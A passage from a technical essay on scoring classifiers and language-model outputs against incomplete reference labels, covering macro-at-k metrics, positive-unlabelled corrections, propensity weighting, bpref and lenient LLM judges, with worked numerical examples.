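Choosing for breadth produced only about 40,000 hits among some 920,000 predictions for about 307,000 test products, whereas choosing for precision produced about 767,000 hits. Nobody would want the breadth-maximising system on a shopping site, so breadth is a poor target by itself. Choosing for per-label F1 looks like a much better compromise, because it reached almost the same breadth and kept most of the precision. Schultheis and colleagues also tried maximising a weighted mix of precision and per-label F1, and found that the first large gains in per-label F1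 reduced precision only slightly.

Per-label F1 with a fixed output count belongs to a family of scores called "macro-at-k". To compute one, a researcher has each system output exactly k labels per input, scores each label separately and averages the results. Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues (2024) explain in *Consistent algorithms for multi-label classification with macro-at-k metrics* that the fixed count prevents a system from maximising per-label precision by predicting nothing, or per-label recall by predicting everything. Breadth has the same problem as recall, since extra outputs can never lower it.

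They also derive the best way to choose outputs for per-label recall, which is to take the k labels with the highest values of

probability that the label fits this input / share of all inputs the label fits.

One rule for choosing labels divides each label's probability for a listing by the share of all listings it fits. If "kettle" has a probability of 0.8 and fits 10% of listings, its value is 8. If "enamel kettle" has a probability of 0.1 and fits 0.1% of listings, its value is 100, so the system should output it first. The rule divides by this share because one hit adds a tenth to the recall of a label that fits ten listings, but only a thousandth to the recall of one that fits 1,000. On AmazonCat with three outputs, the rule raised per-label recall from 12.4% to 60.0% and lowered precision from 78.3% to 48.6%.

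*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) arrives at the same ratio by maximizing "macro-coverage", the chance that a system's set of candidate answers contains the right one, averaged over the labels. Including the candidates whose ratio is above a threshold gives the best macro-coverage for a given average set size. *A General Online Algorithm for Optimizing Complex Performance Metrics* (2024) extends this line of work to systems that handle inputs one after another, and tests per-label F1 and recall with three outputs per input.

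### Breadth still depends on the reference set

A correct prediction adds to breadth only if the label is on record for that input. Suppose a system gets a label right for t different inputs. If labels go missing independently at random, the chance that at least one of these predictions counts is

1 − (1 − c)^t,

where c is the labelled share. At c = 0.2, a label that the system gets right 20 times is almost certain to count (99%), while a label it gets right once has only a 20% chance.

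Random omission can therefore reverse a ranking by breadth, even when two systems produce the same number of outputs. Suppose System F gets 50 labels right, 20 times each, and System G gets 100 labels right, once each. G has twice F's true breadth, but at c = 0.2, F gets credit for about 49 labels and G for only 20. Random omission does not, however, change the order of expected B@k scores.

Selective omission probably makes the error larger in practice, because the rare labels that breadth is meant to reward are also the most likely to be missing. Schultheis and colleagues argue that missing labels and rare labels are separate problems that need different tools. A label may be rare because it applies to few items or because annotators often miss it, and neither breadth nor a macro-at-k score can distinguish the two.

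### When a program can list the facts

In some domains a program can build the reference set from data, so a researcher can measure how much a system leaves out without relying on what annotators recorded. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) does this for Formula 1. Language models received timing data from races and explained decisions such as when a driver changed tyres. A program derived the facts each explanation should contain, including the laps of pit stops, the types of tyre and the finishing position. Another language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program checked them against the data. Precision is the share of claims the data support, and recall is the share of the listed facts that the explanation states correctly.

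| Model and language | Claims per answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3, Portuguese | 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Portuguese | 11.7 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| grok-4.3, English | 8.9 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 8.2 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 |

In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of six models and the lowest F1. GPT-5.5 was only 0.001 behind on precision, and three other models had F1 scores within 0.02 of grok-4.3's, but Claude led on F1 by a large margin. In English, grok-4.3 wrote about twice as many claims and had the highest F1, so its sparse output wasn't a fixed trait.

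With a full list of facts, F1 penalised the sparse Portuguese answers instead of rewarding them. How incomplete would the list have to be to change that? If facts were missing at random and the scorer counted claims about them as errors, the F-beta rule implies that grok-4.3 would overtake Claude only at a labelled share below about 10%. (This is approximate, because claims and facts don't match one to one.)

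Santillana also tested whether the models left facts out because nobody had asked for them. With an English prompt to include every supportable fact, recall rose for only two of five models, and average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. For grok-4.3 it surprisingly fell from 0.84 to 0.27, while precision stayed at 0.88. Santillana warns that failed claim extractions can be scored as zero, which makes recall look too low. This problem had reversed a ranking until rescoring corrected it. The Portuguese result is better supported than the prompt experiment because, on the main test, an extraction model from a different company gave the same ranking of systems.

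The same approach worked for weather forecasts, where each record holds a few facts such as temperature and wind. The most precise model again did not have the highest recall, though the effect was milder because there were fewer facts to leave out.

Even these lists are complete only for the types of fact the program can derive, and the scoring ignores claims of any other type. The data given to one model included the fact that a driver's teammate had been protected, but not the teammate's name. The model named Verstappen and added a swing in the title fight that also wasn't in the data. The answer still got perfect precision because the extraction step had no category for either claim.

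## Can F1 be corrected without labelling everything?

F1 can be corrected without labelling everything if labels are missing at random and a researcher knows roughly what share of them was recorded. If some labels are more likely to be missing than others, the researcher also needs to know the probability that each label was recorded, and hardly anyone knows this. It is then safer to have people judge a random sample of each system's outputs that match no reference label. Sometimes a hundred outputs per system is enough.

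### What the recorded labels reveal

Under random omission, an incomplete reference set is enough to estimate recall but not precision. The missing piece is P, the total number of correct labels. A system's correct outputs number recall × P, so

true precision = recall × P / outputs.

System A finds 18% of the reference labels with 20 outputs. The reference set is compatible with P being either 100 or 50. A would have 18 correct outputs and a precision of 0.90 in the first case, and 9 correct outputs and a precision of 0.45 in the second.

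The reference set holds cP labels, where c is the labelled share, so knowing either c or P is enough to calculate the other. But Bekker and Davis explain that neither can be determined from the data alone, since a reference set may be small because labels are missing or because few labels are correct.

One way to estimate c is to find a group of cases that are all certainly correct and check what share of them are on record. For example, every listing titled "camping kettle" surely fits that phrase. If the phrase is on record for 30% of those listings, c is about 0.3. This again assumes that labels are missing at random, but buyers may well find such listings more easily than vaguely titled ones, which would make 0.3 too high.

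Outside sources can sometimes show how common positives are. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of health insurance records, which omit undiagnosed diabetes. Medical studies report how common the disease really is.

### Three corrections on the same example

At c = 0.2, A has an observed precision of 0.18 and a recall of 0.18, while B has an observed precision of 0.10 and a recall of 0.50. A ranks first on observed F1, but B ranks first again under each of three corrections.

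| Score | A (sparse) | B (prolific) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed F1 | 0.18 | 0.167 |
| F-beta with β = 1/√c | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Lee–Liu criterion, with 1,000 candidates | 1.62 | 2.50 |
| F1 after dividing precision by c | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| True F1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Missing labels make F1 behave like an F-beta score that undervalues recall, so a larger β compensates. With β = 1/√c, about 2.24 here, every score equals (1 + c)/2 times the true F1. A's score doesn't change because its observed precision and recall are equal, so their weighting has no effect. Choosing this β requires knowing c, and anyone who knows c can recover the true F1 directly by dividing observed precision by c before computing F1.

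The remaining correction doesn't need c. Lee and Liu (2003), in *Learning with Positive and Unlabeled Examples Using Weighted Logistic Regression*, proposed a measure proportional to precision times recall:

recall² / share of candidates predicted positive.

A candidate here is an input paired with a label it might have. True precision is recall × P / outputs, where P is the number of correct candidates and outputs is the number of candidates the system predicts. Precision times recall is therefore recall² × P / outputs. P is the same for every system in the test, so recall² / outputs ranks the systems in the same order as precision times recall.

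However, the product of precision and recall penalises a gap between the two less than F1 does. A system with 100 outputs has a higher true F1 than A if at least 31 of them are correct, but it needs 41 to beat A on the Lee–Liu criterion. If it has 31 to 40 correct outputs, the criterion wrongly ranks it below A.

The criterion can also overrate systems that output many candidates. Luo and colleagues used it on their Ethereum data, where half of the addresses in each test counted as illicit. In one comparison of six classifiers, the one that scored highest on the criterion had a recall of 99% and a precision of 50.1%, so it must have flagged almost every address. Four of the other five had a higher F1. A system that outputs every candidate always scores exactly 1, so a score near 1 is not evidence of a good system.

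### When the labelled share is wrong

The next table shows precision divided by various guesses at c, whose true value is 0.2. It also includes a weaker prolific system, which produces 100 outputs, 28 of them correct.

| Assumed c | A | B | Weaker prolific system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 (true) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

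A and B come out in the right order for any guess below 0.8, though their scores may be far off. If the guess is too low, it overcorrects. At 0.1, the weaker prolific system overtakes A, but A's corrected precision would be an impossible 180%, which is a sign that the guess is too low.

The same sign appears on DocRED, where omission is selective. Judging by Re-DocRED's labels, c is about 0.35 there. Dividing KD-DocRE's precision on the old labels by 0.35 gives an impossible 182%. The corrected F1 is 0.94, but the model scored 0.48 on the fuller labels. If the earlier estimate of the prolific version's hits is right, all three corrections would still rank the standard version above the more prolific one.

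### Estimating whole performance curves

Many classifiers score every candidate, so a researcher can vary the score needed for acceptance and plot the results. A precision-recall curve shows the precision at each level of recall. An ROC curve plots recall against the share of wrong candidates that the classifier accepts. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random correct candidate gets a higher score than a random wrong one.

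Claesen and colleagues estimate both curves from incomplete labels. Suppose 60% of the known positives are among a classifier's 1,000 highest-scoring examples. If positives were left unlabelled at random, about 60% of the hidden positives should be there too. A researcher who knows how many hidden positives exist can then estimate how many of the top 1,000 predictions are right and how many are wrong. Repeating the calculation at every threshold gives a curve, and resampling the known positives gives upper and lower limits.

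Claesen and colleagues tested this on forest data with 20,000 positive and 20,000 negative examples, keeping the labels of only 1,000 positives. When they used the true share of positives among the unlabelled examples, the limits closely followed the true curves. The limits on the precision-recall curve were wider, and this curve was sensitive to errors in the assumed share. They warn that it is of limited use when only a rough estimate of that share is available.

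They also give an example in which two models swap places on ROC area. If no unlabelled example is positive, the areas are 72.5% and 73.2%. If a tenth are positive, they become 75.5% and 74.7%. This is hard to reconcile with a formula that Jain and colleagues proved later:

true area = (observed area − α/2) / (1 − α),

where α is the share of unlabelled examples that are positive. Every model in a test has the same α, so correcting for it can't change their order. The formula gives 75.0% and 75.8% for the two models. One possible explanation is that the method ran out of unlabelled examples near the top of one ranking in which to place the hidden positives. That would suggest that the assumed share didn't fit random omission in the first place.

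Jain and colleagues tested their corrections on twelve datasets, hiding labels at random. Without correction, the error in the area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.158 to 0.752. With the true α, the error was at most 0.163. When an algorithm had to estimate α, the correction still helped on eleven of the twelve datasets.

The exception was the Bank dataset, where the true area was 0.478. The error was 0.158 without correction, 0.029 with the true α and 0.382 with the estimated α. Only 9.5% of the unlabelled examples were positive, and the estimate of that share was off by about 24 percentage points on average. The paper's statement that corrected measures were "uniformly more accurate" doesn't hold for Bank when α is estimated.

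Developers have a related problem when they tune a classifier without any confirmed negatives. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, compared 17 methods of learning from positive and unlabelled examples. They point out that many earlier papers had tuned such methods on validation data that included negatives, which real users of the methods wouldn't have. They tested two substitutes:

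- Proxy accuracy estimates accuracy from the positive and unlabelled examples, but needs the true share of positives.
- Proxy AUC is the ROC area with every unlabelled example treated as negative. It needs no such number.

Under random omission, each substitute ranks classifiers correctly on average by the measure it stands in for, but that measure can still be a bad guide to F1. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), for example, doesn't depend on the classification threshold, whereas F1 does. On one set of photographs, choosing the settings of a method called VPU by proxy AUC gave a test F1 of 42.7, while choosing them by proxy accuracy gave 84.2.

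Wang and colleagues found that tests can also be unfair to methods that assume the unlabelled examples are a representative sample of all examples, because test designers often remove the labelled positives from that sample. Putting those positives back during training raised one method's F1 on the same photographs from 81.1 to 86.0. No method scored best on every dataset and measure.

### Giving more credit for labels that often go missing

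When omission is selective, each label needs its own correction, such as the weighted score of Jain, Prabhu and Varma (a different Jain). This score divides each hit by the label's *propensity*, which is its chance of being recorded, so a hit on a label with a propensity of 0.2 counts as five.

In the test where 60% of popular items' labels and 20% of obscure items' labels are on record, System D has 18 expected hits, all on popular items, while System E has 6 on popular items and 8 on obscure ones. Dividing the hits by these recording rates gives 18/0.6 = 30 for D and 6/0.6 + 8/0.2 = 50 for E. Those are their true numbers of correct outputs, so E moves back ahead. F1 also needs P, which the researcher can estimate by dividing the reference set's 30 popular and 10 obscure labels by the same rates, giving 30/0.6 + 10/0.2 = 100.

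The propensities are hard to estimate. Jain, Prabhu and Varma estimated them for Wikipedia using its category tree. For example, ten articles carried the category "14th century in Italy", and another 45 carried only a narrower category inside it, which gives a propensity of 10/55, or 18%. From many such cases they fitted a curve that predicts a label's propensity from how often it occurs in the data. They fitted another curve to Amazon purchases, and for datasets without such clues they recommended averaging the two curves' parameters.

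Schultheis and colleagues show that this curve can't describe how people label things, because the propensities it gives depend on the size of the dataset. Copying all the data leaves the labelling process unchanged but pushes every propensity towards 1. With the Wikipedia settings and 1.78 million articles, a category that occurs once has a propensity of about 7%. A hundred copies of the data would raise it to about 32%.

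Only around 40,000 of the 500,000 Wikipedia categories had enough narrower categories to be used in the fit. About 300,000 had none, so this method could never count them as missing.

Weighted precision can exceed 100%, which suggests that the propensities are wrong. On one Amazon dataset, a classifier's weighted precision for its top prediction was 326%. Published results usually divide by the highest score that any system could get, which brings this down to 30%. This keeps the systems in the same order but hides the scores above 100%.

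Rough propensities may still be better than none for training. Schultheis and colleagues trained classifiers on the Yahoo R3 ratings with several sets of propensities and tested them on the randomly chosen items.

| Propensities used in training | Precision of the top prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 60.8% |
| Curve with the default settings | 66.0% |
| Curve refitted to this dataset | 48.6% |
| Measured separately for each item | 73.7% |

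The propensities could be measured because each test user had rated 10 random items out of 1,000, so any item a user likes has a known 1% chance of being among the random ratings. Dividing an item's frequency in those ratings by 0.01 gives its true popularity, and comparing this with its frequency in the ordinary ratings gives its propensity. Schultheis and colleagues recommend collecting a small test set like this, even though it is costly.

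### Judging a sample of the unmatched outputs

A cheaper option is to judge only what the systems output. Suppose a test is 100 times the size of the A and B example. B now has 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 match the reference set and 9,000 don't. Of the unmatched ones, 4,000 are correct, but nobody knows this yet. A researcher picks 100 of them at random, and people judge 44 to be correct. B's estimated precision is then

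(1,000 + 0.44 × 9,000) / 10,000 = 0.50.

If v is the share judged correct, the 95% sampling error is about 1.96 · √(v(1 − v)/100). This is largest at v = 0.5, where it is about ±10 percentage points. For B's precision, it is about ±9 points because the 1,000 matched outputs need no judging. The method works regardless of how labels went missing, if the researcher samples each system separately.

F1 still depends on P, the total number of correct labels, but the ranking may not. By the crossing formula, A would beat B only if P were below 2,500, and B alone seems to have found about 5,000 correct labels. A hundred judgements are not quite enough to confirm the ranking, though. If B had only 4,100 correct outputs, the bottom of its range, the crossing point would be about 4,200, and A could still win if P were between those two numbers. Judging 400 outputs per system would halve the error,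 which would be enough to confirm the order.

Some of the doubtful rankings covered earlier could be checked with even less work. In AACR-Bench, Claude without context would overtake the Claude agent if about 10% of its unmatched comments were valid, even if all of the agent's unmatched comments were valid too. If people judged 100 of the unmatched comments from Claude without context and accepted half, the true share would almost certainly be between 40% and 60%, well above the 10% needed. They would also have to identify comments that describe the same defect, since each defect should count only once.

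### Skipping outputs that nobody has judged

Another option is to leave unjudged outputs out of the score, as Buckley and Voorhees did with bpref. Lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, *Advanced Topics in Information Retrieval* (2014), give its formula:

bpref = (1/R) · Σ [1 − min(rejected items ranked higher, R) / min(R, N)].

R is the number of items that assessors judged correct, N is the number they rejected, and the sum runs over the correct items that the system returned. Suppose assessors accepted "camping kettle" and "enamel kettle" and rejected "garden hose", and a system returns, in order, "camping kettle", "blue kettle", "garden hose" and "enamel kettle". "Camping kettle" scores 1 and "enamel kettle" scores 0 because the rejected "garden hose" ranks above it, so bpref is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The unjudged "blue kettle" does not affect the score.

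Bpref needs rejected items, but most of the reference sets discussed here record only correct labels. Without rejections, nothing lowers the score of a returned correct item, so bpref becomes the same as recall, and a system could get a perfect score by outputting everything.

Even with rejections, bpref is better for ranking systems than for measuring their performance. With complete judgements, it approximates average precision, a standard search metric. *Estimating average precision with incomplete and imperfect judgments* reports that bpref moves further from average precision as judgements become incomplete, although it still ranks systems similarly. Buttcher and colleagues instead used a program to fill in the missing judgements from the existing ones. This was more accurate than bpref and the other methods they tried, especially when the existing judgements were numerous but heavily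 biased against some systems.

### Letting a language model judge

A language model can judge every unmatched output, which removes the sampling error but adds the model's own mistakes. Evidence on the size of this new error is mixed. Mixtral agreed poorly with human judges of eBay phrases until researchers fine-tuned it, while the panel of models in PROBE, the bug-finding test, usually agreed with human graders. However, the PROBE panel could run the code, and a model judging search phrases has no similar check.

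A lenient judge favours prolific systems, the opposite of what missing labels do. Suppose the judge is a model that accepts 95% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. In the enlarged test, only 200 of A's 1,640 unmatched outputs are wrong, so A's estimated precision would be 0.904, close to the true 0.90. B has 5,000 wrong outputs, of which the model would accept 2,000, so B's estimated precision would be 0.68 instead of 0.50. A similar bias may explain why most of PUSL's lead over the more prolific One2One disappeared when GPT-4 replaced people as the judge of eBay phrases.

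A researcher can correct for leniency by having people check some of the same outputs. If the model accepts a share a of the correct outputs and a share b of the wrong ones, and accepts a share m overall, then

true share correct = (m − b) / (a − b).

For B's unmatched outputs, m is 0.644, and (0.644 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) gives 0.44, which is correct. If the judge is more lenient towards one system's style of output than another's, a single pair of error rates won't fit both, so people need to check a sample from each system.
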